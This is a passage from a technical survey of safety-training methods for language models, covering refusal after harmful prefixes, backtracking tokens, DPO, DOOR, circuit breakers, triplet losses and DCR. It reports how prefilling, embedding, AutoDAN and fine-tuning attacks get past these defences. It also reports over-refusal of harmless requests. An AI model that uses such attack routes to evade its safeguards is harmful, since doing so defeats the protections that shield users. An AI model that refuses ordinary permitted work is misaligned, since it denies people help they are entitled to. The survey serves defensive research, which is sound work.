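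In their idealised definition, the probability that the model gives each correct next token approaches 1 as the text continues.

A model learns very little from a token it already expects. Suppose an untuned model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 after a harmful request, and "that" a probability of 0.95 after "Sorry, I can't help with". The ordinary loss pushes up each token with a strength of 1 − *p*, which is 0.98 for "Sorry" and only 0.05 for "that", so nearly all the learning happens at the first word.

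Lyu and colleagues turn this into a general bound. Let *A* be the table of numbers that describes how the next-token probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>* respond to small changes in the model's scores. The sum of the squares of its entries satisfies

$$\|A\|^2 \;\le\; 1-\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; 1-(1-\epsilon)^2 \;<\; 2\epsilon$$

The middle step holds because one of the probabilities is above 1 − *ε*. With *ε* = 0.01, the size of *A* is below √0.02, or about 0.14. Changing the model's parameters slightly then has little effect on its predictions at that position and does little to improve the training objective. They prove that this remains true over many training steps, provided the steps are small enough, and that it applies to DPO as well as supervised fine-tuning.

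Real models are much less certain than the definition requires. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama models on 256 harmful requests and found that the probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers. But it rose only to around 0.5, rather than nearly 1, because there are many ways of wording the same thing. With *ε* = 0.5 the bound is 1, which rules out almost nothing. At a probability of 0.5, a token still gets about half the push that an unexpected token gets. The theory therefore explains why learning is strongest at the start, but not why later tokens change so little.

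*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation. Early tokens are context for everything that follows, so the losses on many later tokens help train how the model handles them. A late token affects little beyond its own prediction, so any target late in an answer would get a weak training signal. Lyu and colleagues instead argue that the signal is weak only if the model already expects the target, and "sorry" in the middle of a harmful answer is very unexpected. The late refusals that RTO produced fit Lyu and colleagues' explanation more easily, although RTO might also make up for a weak signal at each position by training on so many of them.

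### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

If models tend to continue in whatever direction an answer has taken, later parts of the answer are weak points as well as the start. Lyu and colleagues tested this by starting the model's answer with part of a refusal, switching at a random point to a passage from a harmful answer, and letting the model continue.

They compared three ways of further training Llama 2 7B Chat: on ordinary refusals, on refusals after a 50-token harmful prefix, and on refusals after a 50-token harmful passage inserted into a refusal. For the inserted passages, they tried 32 random positions in each example and trained on the one where the model most strongly favoured the harmful continuation over a fresh refusal. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

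| Further training | Inserted, 25 tokens | Inserted, 100 tokens | Prefilled, 25 tokens | Prefilled, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| After a harmful prefix | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| After an inserted passage | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training with harmful prefixes also helped against inserted passages, but less than against prefilling. Whether a model recovers therefore depends partly on how closely the harmful start resembles those in its training. Training with inserted passages worked well in both tests on this model. On Gemma 2 9B, however, 100-token prefilling attacks succeeded somewhat more often after training with inserted passages (29.2%) than after training with prefixes (22.6%).

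Lyu and colleagues did not test RTO. It might have the same gap, because it trains the model to refuse at every position of a harmful answer but never after the beginning of a refusal.

### Resetting an unsafe answer

A model trained with harmful prefixes leaves the harmful start in its answer and follows it with an apology. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), the model instead learns to produce a special reset token when its answer has become unsafe, and then to write a new answer. The software that runs the model deletes everything up to and including the reset token before returning the answer to the user.

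The training begins with supervised fine-tuning. For a request *x* with a safe answer *y*⁺ and an unsafe answer *y*⁻, the loss is

$$-\log P_\theta\big(\text{reset},\, y^+ \mid x, \text{start of } y^-\big) \;-\; \log P_\theta\big(y^+ \mid x\big)$$

averaged over the examples. The unsafe words are again only context. To decide where to cut an unsafe answer, the researchers tried random points until a safety classifier judged the part before the cut to be unsafe. This avoids teaching the model to reset after a few innocent words.

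That stage had almost no effect, because the models hardly ever reset. Llama 3 8B did so in 0.2% of its answers to harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues then used DPO with two kinds of answer pairs. In some pairs, the preferred answer starts unsafely, resets and becomes safe, while the rejected answer starts with the same words and continues unsafely. DPO depends on the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, so the shared opening cancels out and the model gets no reward for writing it. Other pairs discourage needless resets by preferring a safe answer to one that starts safely, resets and turns unsafe.

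After DPO, the model reset 49.9% of its answers to harmful requests. On 1,033 such requests, 1.5% of its final answers were unsafe, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. For Gemma 2 2B, the rate fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. Answers to ordinary questions were about as good as before, and the models almost never reset them.

The model without resets was unsafe only about 5% of the time, so a model that resets half its answers must often be discarding harmless text. Resetting delayed the first useful word by about a second on harmful requests. The company running the model can reduce the delay by lowering the probability of the reset token. A small reduction in that probability removed most of the delay with little loss of safety, while the largest reduction the researchers tried doubled the share of unsafe answers.

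Resetting was most effective against prefilling, where the attack success rate on Llama fell from 85.0% to 2.6%. It was least effective against AutoDAN, whose long prompts look unlike anything in the training data. AutoDAN's success rate fell from 84% to 37% on Llama, and only from 82% to 60% on Gemma. Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack that searches for prompts that make a reset unlikely throughout the answer. It succeeded 21% of the time on Llama, not much more than the standard automated attack's 16.5%.

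All these tests assume that the attacker cannot interfere with the reset token. This is reasonable for a company's own chatbot, but someone who runs a downloaded copy of the model can stop it from producing the token, or read the text that the token was supposed to delete.

### Replacing only the faulty passage

Starting again is wasteful when a long, useful answer contains one bad sentence. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to go back only as far as the fault. In one of their examples, an answer about what makes a good leader includes the sentence "He is smart and confident." The model is meant to notice the assumption that leaders are men, replace the sentence with "They are smart and confident", and carry on.

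To replace a faulty passage, the model produces a backtrack token, copies the passage, produces a replace token and writes the new version. The copied passage counts in the loss, so BSAFE trains the model to write harmful text, but only after the backtrack token and only as a copy of text already in the answer.

Sel and colleagues tested BSAFE on 100 answers that began well and then turned harmful, with the first harmful words already written. Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases after ordinary instruction tuning, 45% with a "reset" method and 9% with BSAFE. The comparison favours BSAFE because the test examples resemble BSAFE's training data. The reset method is also unclear, because Sel and colleagues attribute it to Qi and colleagues, whose recovery examples have no reset token.

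BSAFE's training data made answers worse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers had a stronger model compare answers from a BSAFE-trained model with those from an ordinary one. The BSAFE model won only 28.2% of the comparisons. Another model had written the BSAFE training examples, including the answers, and many were bland. The researchers then inserted harmful passages into good answers from the model they were training, and used the original text as the correct continuation. The model trained on this data won 49.4% of comparisons.

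They also dropped the copying. In the new version, the model names the kind of violation and states how many tokens to delete. After supervised fine-tuning on this format, they used reinforcement learning, with another language model as the judge. The rewards were:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Deletes a harmful passage and continues well | +1 |
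| Deletes a harmful passage but continues badly | −0.2 |
| Deletes a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Leaves a harmful passage in the answer | −1 |

The model practised on its own answers, so it learned to correct the mistakes it actually makes. On a set of harmful requests from real users, 24% to 28% of attempts succeeded against the ordinary models, 14% to 17% after supervised fine-tuning on the improved data, and 1% or 2% after reinforcement learning.

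When Sel and colleagues prevented the final model from backtracking, harmful requests succeeded 18% of the time instead of 1%, compared with 24% for the ordinary model. The training had therefore made the model's first attempts only a little safer, and most of the protection came from deleting what it had written. This means the defence depends on the software that carries out the deletions.

### Bad starts in a model's reasoning

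Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can also start badly. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), from Meta, describes RECAP, a method that begins the model's reasoning with a flawed passage and uses reinforcement learning to reward a good final answer. To earn the reward, the model has to notice the flaw and correct its reasoning.

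*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same idea in half of its training data. It pairs harmful requests with reasoning that leads towards compliance, and harmless requests with overcautious reasoning from a model that refuses too much. The model being trained therefore also practises abandoning needless refusals. DeRTa's training lacks this practice, which may be one reason it made models refuse so many harmless requests.

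The researchers generated the flawed reasoning the same way for training and testing, so good test results could partly reflect the model's familiarity with that style. *INSEP* (2026) describes a defence against attacks that edit a model's parameters to remove its refusals. Part of the training teaches the model to refuse after one of 86 agreeable openings, such as "Certainly, here is". The tests use different openings, so they don't overlap with the training in this way.

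These openings contain no harmful text. If they worked as well as real harmful prefixes, developers could teach a model to recover from a bad start without showing it any harmful answers. However, INSEP combines them with other kinds of training, so a fair test would need to compare the two types of prefix with everything else unchanged.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to write an assessment of the conversation, then a decision, and only then a reply. This training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, and most strongly near the decision, rather than mainly in the first few tokens. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe, depending on the new decision. An attacker who could write the decision for the model could therefore still cause unsafe replies.

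## Training on contrasts between safe and harmful cases

Contrastive training moves the model away from harmful text, which training with harmful prefixes uses only as context for a refusal. It pushes safe and harmful cases apart, either in the probabilities of whole answers or in the model's internal activations. Researchers have applied it to pairs of answers, to the activations behind those answers, and to requests that look alike but differ in intent.

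### Pairs of answers

DPO is the most widely used contrastive method. For a request *x* with a safe answer *y*⁺ and a harmful answer *y*⁻, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

averaged over the pairs. *P*<sub>ref</sub> comes from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the loss responds to departures from the copy. The loss falls when the safe answer gains probability relative to the harmful one.

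Suppose the frozen copy, given the request for a message about the classmate's singing, assigns a probability of 0.02 to the safe answer and 0.10 to the harmful one, and that *β* is 0.5. Before training, the model gives the same probabilities as the copy, so both fractions are 1 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The table shows three ways training could lower the loss.

| Result of training | Safe answer | Harmful answer | All other answers | DPO loss |
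|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.880 | 0.69 |
| Safe answer rises, harmful answer falls | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.910 | 0.41 |
| Only the harmful answer falls | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.955 | 0.41 |
| Both fall | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.9775 | 0.41 |

The loss is the same in all three cases because the ratio of the safe answer's probability to the harmful answer's has quadrupled in each, from 0.2 to 0.8. In the last row, the model has become less likely to give the safe answer. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, some of which may also be harmful.

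The gradient raises the log probability of the safe answer and lowers that of the harmful one with equal strength. That strength is *β* times a factor that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap between the answers grows. In the example, the factor drops to 0.33. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a model can degenerate without this factor.

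*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same factor is a drawback for safety. With *β* at 0.5, the factor falls below 0.02 once the ratio of the safe answer's probability to the harmful answer's has grown about 2,400-fold, so learning almost stops even if the safe answer is still improbable.

### Why DPO teaches little about stopping midway

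Lyu and colleagues wrote out DPO's gradient token by token. One part raises the probability of each token in the refusal given the ones before it, and the other lowers the probability of each token in the harmful answer given the ones before it. Neither part raises the probability of a refusal after the start of a harmful answer, which is what a model needs to resist a prefilling attack.

The second part might still help by making the harmful continuation less likely. As in refusal training, however, the training signal is weak on words the model already expects, so it mostly affects the opening of the response. This fits DPO's weak results in the comparison with DeRTa.

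### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed the outcome in the last row of the table and, in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement. They trained small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers, to rule out other causes in the data. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

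A model scores each word by how well its final activations line up with that word's direction. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the activations along the difference between the two words' directions. The subtraction cancels what the words have in common, such as their negative meaning. What remains may line up better with "Yes" than with "No", and the training would then raise the score of "Yes" more than that of "No".

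For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. If *S*⁺ is the sum of the final activations over the preferred answer and *S*⁻ the sum over the rejected one, the score is

$$S^+\cdot S^- - \|S^+\|^2$$

A higher score means that the pair is more likely to lower the probability of its own preferred answer.

Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented this more effectively than adding an ordinary loss on the preferred answers. A refusal paired with a detailed harmful answer should therefore be safer training data than two refusals that differ only in wording.

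Several variants of DPO adjust the pairs or their weights. According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO swaps the two answers if people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, and requires a wider gap when only one is safe. This matters because people who judge helpfulness may well prefer the answer that complies. *Suan* (2026) nevertheless reports likelihood displacement in preference methods designed for safety. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that models learn the two answers in a pair unevenly, and compensates by adjusting the strength of training on each.

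### DOOR

Zhao, Cai and colleagues split DPO's single comparison into two separate goals. Their method, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), has the loss

$$-\log P_\theta(y^+\mid x, y^-_{<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

The first term trains the model to give the safe answer after a harmful prefix of random length, much as in Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. It doesn't depend on the gap between the safe and harmful answers, so it continues to train the model after DPO would have stopped.

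The second term is meant to remove harmful knowledge. It resembles DPO without a preferred answer and lowers the probability of the whole harmful answer. Its updates have a weight of 1 at the start, and this weight shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was in the frozen copy. With *β* at 0.5, the weight is 0.18 when the harmful answer is 100 times less likely than before. The shrinking weight avoids the kind of breakdown that Coalson and colleagues saw, where the penalty could always fall further.

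The researchers trained a copy of each model to comply with harmful requests and collected its harmful answers. They also trained on ordinary requests, which they gave 80% of the total weight, to preserve the model's general ability.

A weighted version of DOOR gives more weight to the words that turn an answer into a refusal, such as "cannot". Each word's weight is the fifth root of the ratio of its probability in a DPO-trained model to its probability in the reference model, so a word that DPO had made 32 times as likely would count double.

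The table gives attack success rates (ASR, in per cent) for Llama 3 8B. For all the trained models, including the one trained with DPO, training included refusing after harmful prefixes. The multi-turn attack moves the conversation towards the harmful request over several messages.

| Training | Prefilling | Attack published with AdvBench | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 |
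| Refusals only | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 |
| Weighted DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 |

Training on refusals after harmful prefixes provided most of the protection against prefilling, lowering the rate from 54.7% to 7.1% without a penalty on harmful answers. The penalty helped somewhat more against the two automated attacks. None of the methods did much against multi-turn attacks, perhaps because the training data contained only single exchanges.

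DPO defended less well against prefilling attacks than plain refusal training did, even with the same harmful prefixes. After a harmful start, the DPO model gave the safe answer's words a lower average probability than the untrained model did. The attack success rate still fell, so the DPO model must have learned to avoid the harmful continuation without learning the refusal it was shown. The last row of the DPO example shows this pattern.

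DPO also reduced general ability the most. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Gemma 2 2B scored 53.6% before training, 47.8% after DPO and 50.4% after DOOR. Llama's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 40.9% to 45.6% after DPO but barely changed, at 40.7%, after DOOR. The extra emphasis on refusal words in the weighted version of DOOR raised it to 44.0%.

The researchers call the second term "unlearning", but their tests measured what the models wrote under attack. A model can stop giving an answer but still contain the facts, as Orgad and colleagues showed when further training brought harmful answers back.

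### Penalising meanings instead of exact words

DOOR's second term, like the unlikelihood loss, does not determine what the model writes instead of a harmful word, so "dumb" may replace "stupid". *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) introduces a loss that also discourages words with similar meanings.

The method starts from the earth mover's distance, which measures the work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, as if probability were soil. The work is the amount moved multiplied by the distance it travels. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in the model. If "stupid" has a cosine of 0.9 with "dumb" and 0 with "kind", the distances are 0.1 and 1, so moving probability from "stupid" to "kind" takes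 ten times as much work as moving the same amount to "dumb".

The exact distance is expensive to compute in general, so the researchers used a simpler quantity. For each word *h* of a harmful answer, the loss is

$$-\Big\| e_h-\sum_{w} P_\theta(w\mid \text{text so far})\,e_w\Big\|^2$$

where *e<sub>w</sub>* is the embedding of word *w*, scaled to length 1. The sum is the average embedding of the model's possible next words. Training moves that average away from the embedding of the harmful word. If the model puts all its probability on "dumb", the loss is −0.2, and if it puts all of it on "kind", the loss is −2.

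The simpler quantity is a reasonable substitute for the earth mover's distance. Each training example has only one harmful next word, so the earth mover's distance measures what it takes to move all of the model's probability to that word. This equals the average distance from the model's possible next words to the harmful one. The squared length in the formula is at most twice that average, so making it large also makes the earth mover's distance large.

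The method needs no safe answers to harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned four base models on 20,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers and up to 1,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. They used the ordinary loss on the helpful answers and the new loss on the harmful ones. They compared the method with a penalty on the probability of the harmful answer as a whole, and with standard safety tuning on the same requests with safe answers. The table shows how many harmful answers Llama 7B gave to 518 harmful requests.

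| Harmful requests in training | Standard safety tuning | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 0 |
| 100 | 80 | 5 |

With 100 examples, the model trained with the penalty on whole answers still gave 55 harmful answers. The earth mover's loss did not make ordinary answers worse. Another model rated them above an older OpenAI model's answers 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for answers from a model fine-tuned on the ordinary requests alone.

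The most surprising result is that the models began refusing harmless questions from XSTest as they became safer, even though their fine-tuning data contained no examples of refusals to harmful requests. Many people blame such over-refusal, which the researchers call over-alignment, on refusals in the training data. On a plot of over-refusal against safety, all the methods followed the same curve. The models had presumably learned how to refuse in pretraining, and making harmful answers less likely was enough to bring that behaviour out.

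Adding harmless examples did not solve the problem. The researchers had another model write 3,335 harmless prompts using alarming words from the harmful requests, along with helpful answers. Adding these to the training data made Llama 7B less safe. When they increased the penalty on harmful answers to compensate, the model sometimes answered in a language other than English.

Earlier researchers had trained a separate model on the harmful text instead of the main one. In *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022), Xu, He and colleagues trained a second copy of GPT-2 on 130,000 toxic texts that GPT-2 had written. At each step, their method took the original model's ten most likely next words and favoured those with the lowest probability under the toxic copy. On 5,000 very toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts, the average toxicity score fell from 49.2 to 26.1. Running two models made generation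 about 40% slower. Favouring the words that were more likely under the toxic copy raised the score to 58.0, so whoever controls the generation can also use the second model to make the output more toxic.

### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained on the activations that produce a model's answers rather than on contrasts between the answers themselves. They reasoned that many different jailbreaks can lead to the same harmful answer, so disrupting the internal process behind that answer should be more effective than training against each attack.

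Their method needs a frozen copy of the model, a set of harmful texts and a set of texts whose handling should stay the same. Let *h* be the frozen copy's activations on a text and *h*′ those of the model in training. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{harmful}},h'_{\text{harmful}})\big),\qquad L_{\text{retain}}=\|h_{\text{safe}}-h'_{\text{safe}}\|$$

The first loss turns the activations on harmful text away from their old direction. If the old activations point along (1, 0) and the new ones along (0.8, 0.6), the cosine and the loss are both 0.8. If the new ones point along (0, 1), they are perpendicular to the old ones and the loss is zero. Because of the maximum in the formula, the loss stays at zero if they turn further, to (−1, 0). The second loss keeps the activations on other text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss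 and ends with equal weight on both.

Circuit breakers change only how the model internally represents harmful text, without using a next-word loss. The training losses do not specify what the model should write after reading such text, and it usually writes incoherently. The method therefore aims to make the model unable to produce harmful content, whereas safety tuning aims to make it refuse.

When a safety-tuned model reads a harmful request, its activations may represent refusal more than harm. The researchers therefore removed the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. They also included refusals among the texts to be preserved, because the model otherwise lost some of its general ability.

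Zou et al. (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested their training method on two models, using HarmBench requests both without an attack and under nine kinds of attack. Training reduced the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B Instruct. On Llama, the success rate of prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, although the training included no such attacks. Scores on tests of general ability changed by less than 1%. Other teams later tested the same models with stronger attacks, one of which reached a 100% success rate in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024).

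After training, Llama refused ordinary requests more often. Its refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. XSTest was not an independent check because the researchers had included it in the texts used to preserve the model's normal behaviour. Protection also depended on the harmful texts chosen. A model trained on one category of harm resisted that category well but others less well, especially very different ones.

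Zou and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, using the same data to train a probe to recognise the activations of harmful answers. As soon as the probe flagged a token, they replaced the answer with a refusal. For the Llama model, the average ASR over five test conditions was 32.6% without protection, 9.0% with the simplest probe, 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe, and 3.1% with circuit breakers. Each of the three defences refused 6.2% of the WildChat requests. Reading the model's activations without changing them therefore gave much of the benefit. However, the attackers did not know about the probe, and someone who did could design an attack to avoid it.

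### The triplet loss

The circuit-breaker loss moves the activations of harmful text away from their original positions but doesn't specify where they should go. They could end up scattered, or close to those of harmless text. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) used a triplet loss to control where they go.

A triplet loss compares three points. The anchor is the point that training adjusts, the positive is a point it should be near, and the negative is a point it should be far from. With *d* for distance, the loss is

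$$\max\big(0,\ d(\text{anchor},\text{positive})-d(\text{anchor},\text{negative})+m\big)$$

The triplet loss is zero when the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is by at least the margin *m*. If the positive is 3 units away, the negative 4 and the margin 2, the loss is 1. Moving the negative out to 5 units brings the loss to zero, and moving it further doesn't reduce the loss any more. *RepBend*, a related defence without a margin, can keep pushing points apart indefinitely.

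Simko and colleagues applied the loss to both kinds of text:

| Text | Anchor | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Its new activations | Average of the new activations on harmful texts | Its old activations |
| Harmless | Its new activations | Its old activations | Average of the new activations on harmful texts |

Training should therefore move the model's internal representations of harmful texts close together and away from their original positions, while those of harmless texts stay near their original positions and far from the harmful group. A third term in the loss keeps the model's next-word probabilities on harmless text close to the original ones. The training data contained 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless examples.

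The researchers also looked for "hard negatives", meaning harmful activations that closely resemble harmless ones. A safety-tuned model rarely produces these in response to a plain harmful request, so during training they inserted a small extra component at a random layer and trained it to alter the activations so that the model would comply. About 30% of the harmful activations in training came from this component, which the researchers retrained regularly as the model improved.

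The hardest test was an embedding attack, in which an attacker with access to the model's parameters directly adjusts the numbers that represent the input instead of choosing words. The researchers tried six attack settings on each of 41 harmful behaviours and kept the most harmful answer. Two automatic judges, StrongREJECT and HarmBench's classifier, then scored the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Defence | ASR, StrongREJECT | ASR, HarmBench |
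|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% |
| Circuit breakers | 29% | 90% |
| RepBend | 39% | 73% |
| Triplet loss | 12% | 66% |
| Triplet loss with hard negatives | 5% | 76% |

The paper's main result, the drop from 29% to 5%, compares the new defence with circuit breakers, not with the unprotected model. It amounts to 2 successful attacks instead of 12, as scored by StrongREJECT. With HarmBench's judge, the rates are 76% for the new defence and 90% for circuit breakers. Simko and colleagues explain that this judge tends to decide from the first few words, so it counts an attack as successful even if the answer starts by agreeing and then turns into nonsense. StrongREJECT is the better measure of whether attacks produce usable instructions, but HarmBench's higher figures show that most of the protected models still began to comply.

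Hard negatives did not help in every test. Against a strong automated attack on the wording of the prompt, the attack success rate by HarmBench's judge was 14% for circuit breakers, 0% for the plain triplet loss and 4% with hard negatives. Separating harmless from harmful text also helped less than one might expect. A version without this separation or hard negatives let through 3 embedding attacks by StrongREJECT's count, compared with 5 for the full triplet loss. These differences are too small to rank the versions of the triplet loss. On Mistral 7B, all the defences were much weaker, and the triplet loss beat circuit breakers only slightly.

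The triplet loss left performance on ordinary inputs nearly unchanged. With hard negatives, Llama scored 74.9% on school mathematics problems, down from 75.4%, and 63.4% on MMLU, down from 63.7%. RepBend lowered the mathematics score to 49.1%. None of these tests measures over-refusal, and Simko and colleagues warn that their models may produce incoherent text if they misclassify a harmless request as harmful.

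### Requests that only look harmful

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to correct that mistake with Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR). The method contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

Safety tuning causes over-refusal because training a model to refuse one request changes parameters that also determine its response to every other request. How much the refusal spreads to another request depends on how similar the two requests' gradients are. In a model with only two parameters, for example, the gradient of the refusal score for a harmful request might be (3, 1), and a training step might move the parameters by 0.1 times that gradient. For a second request with a gradient of (2, 2), the refusal score would rise by 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 1 × 2), or 0.8. For a third, with a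 gradient of (−1, 3), it would not change.

A real model has billions of parameters and a score for every token, so the researchers approximated this similarity using only the first token of the answer. They compared 25 harmful requests, 25 that only looked harmful and 25 ordinary ones. The similarity between the harmful requests and those that only looked harmful was high and hardly changed during safety tuning. Standard safety tuning therefore does not teach a model to distinguish the two, and a model that learns to refuse one kind also refuses the other. This explains why Lu, Sinha and Varakantham saw over-refusal even when the data contained no refusals.

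DCR adds a stage before safety tuning. It compares the activations of pairs of requests at a middle layer, pulling together pairs from the same group and pushing apart pairs from different groups. It uses the Circle loss, which comes from computer vision:

$$\log\Big[1+\sum_{j} e^{\gamma\,\max(0,\,t_j+m)\,(t_j-m)}\ \sum_{i} e^{\gamma\,\max(0,\,1+m-s_i)\,(1-m-s_i)}\Big]$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the similarity of a pair from the same group and *t<sub>j</sub>* that of a pair from different groups. Lu, Xu and colleagues set the margin *m* to 0.25 and the scale *γ* to 16. If two pairs that each combine a harmful request with a harmless one have similarities of 0.8 and 0.1, their terms in the first sum are about 10,300 and 0.4. Training therefore mainly pushes apart the pair that the model confuses and has little effect on the pair that it already separates.

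The loss acts on activations, but refusals spread through gradients. The researchers proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, activation similarity sets an upper limit on gradient similarity. One assumption is that the later layers stay fixed, so they froze those layers during this stage. Lowering the upper limit does not guarantee that gradient similarity falls, but they also measured it directly and found that it had dropped substantially.

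The contrastive stage used 250 harmless questions from XSTest and 500 harmful requests, all without answers. Safety tuning followed, with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 other harmful requests paired with safe answers. The comparison model had only the safety tuning. The table shows how often each model answered harmless requests that looked harmful, averaged over four test sets that DCR had not trained on, and how often it responded safely to 938 harmful prompts.

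| Model | Harmless requests answered, without DCR | With DCR | Safe responses, without DCR | With DCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 77.5% | 88.3% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0% | 88.0% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.8% | 91.5% | 93% | 91% |

Over-refusal fell by about half in each model, and safety fell by at most two percentage points. The improvement was largest on OR-Bench, where Qwen2.5 7B went from answering 34% of the harmless requests to answering 71%. DCR raised the three models' scores on XSTest to between 93% and 98%, but the models had been trained on those questions.

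The contrast mattered more than the questions. When the researchers added the same XSTest questions to the safety-tuning data instead, the average on the four other test sets rose to 77.5% for Qwen2.5 7B and did not change for the other two models. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which the 3,335 harmless prompts failed.

On Qwen2.5 7B, Surgical, which steers the model's activations away from refusal, reduced over-refusal as much as DCR, with both averaging 88.0%. But Surgical's answers were worse. Another model preferred them to the comparison model's answers only 35.7% of the time, against 45.8% for DCR's. Since 50% would mean equal quality, DCR also made answers somewhat worse. It also lowered Llama's results on several knowledge tests by up to six points.

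### Data requirements and effects on the model

The methods differ in the harmful text they need and in the part of the model's behaviour they change.

| Method | Harmful data | Other data | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Harmful answers | A safe answer for each | Relative probability of whole answers |
| DOOR | Harmful answers | A safe answer for each, ordinary examples | Refusal after a harmful start, lower probability of harmful answers |
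| Earth mover's distance | Harmful answers | Ordinary examples | Next-word probabilities near harmful meanings |
| Circuit breakers | Harmful answers, some without requests | Harmless conversations, refusals | Activations on harmful text |
| Triplet loss | Harmful requests and answers | Harmless conversations | Activations on harmful text and their distance from harmless text |
| DCR | Harmful requests | Harmless requests that look harmful | Activations on requests, before any answer |

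Harmful answers are easy to obtain, because a model without safety tuning will write them. Good safe answers take more work, so the earth mover's method and the two activation methods have an advantage for a developer with little money. DCR needs the least dangerous data, since a list of harmful requests contains no instructions that anyone could follow. Its harmless requests are harder to obtain, because they have to be close enough to harmful ones to confuse the model. People wrote and checked the 250 questions of this kind in XSTest by hand.

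The methods also act at different times. DCR changes how a model represents a request, which should make its first decision more accurate but does not train it to stop once a harmful answer has begun. Circuit breakers and the triplet loss can act at that later point, but when they misfire they can turn a useful answer into nonsense. A developer could combine them with DCR, which ends before safety tuning starts and does not restrict the kind of tuning used. Lu, Xu and colleagues paired DCR only with standard refusal training.

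## Harmful answers as training targets, and prompts that limit the damage

Most of the fine-tuning methods above avoid teaching a model to write harmful answers. Even a little training that does teach this can undo safety tuning and change how the model behaves on unrelated subjects.

### Ten harmful examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a small number of harmful examples can compromise a model's safety training. They fine-tuned two safety-tuned models on 10 to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, then tested them on 330 other harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the new answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that scored 5.

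| Model | Before | After 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.0% |

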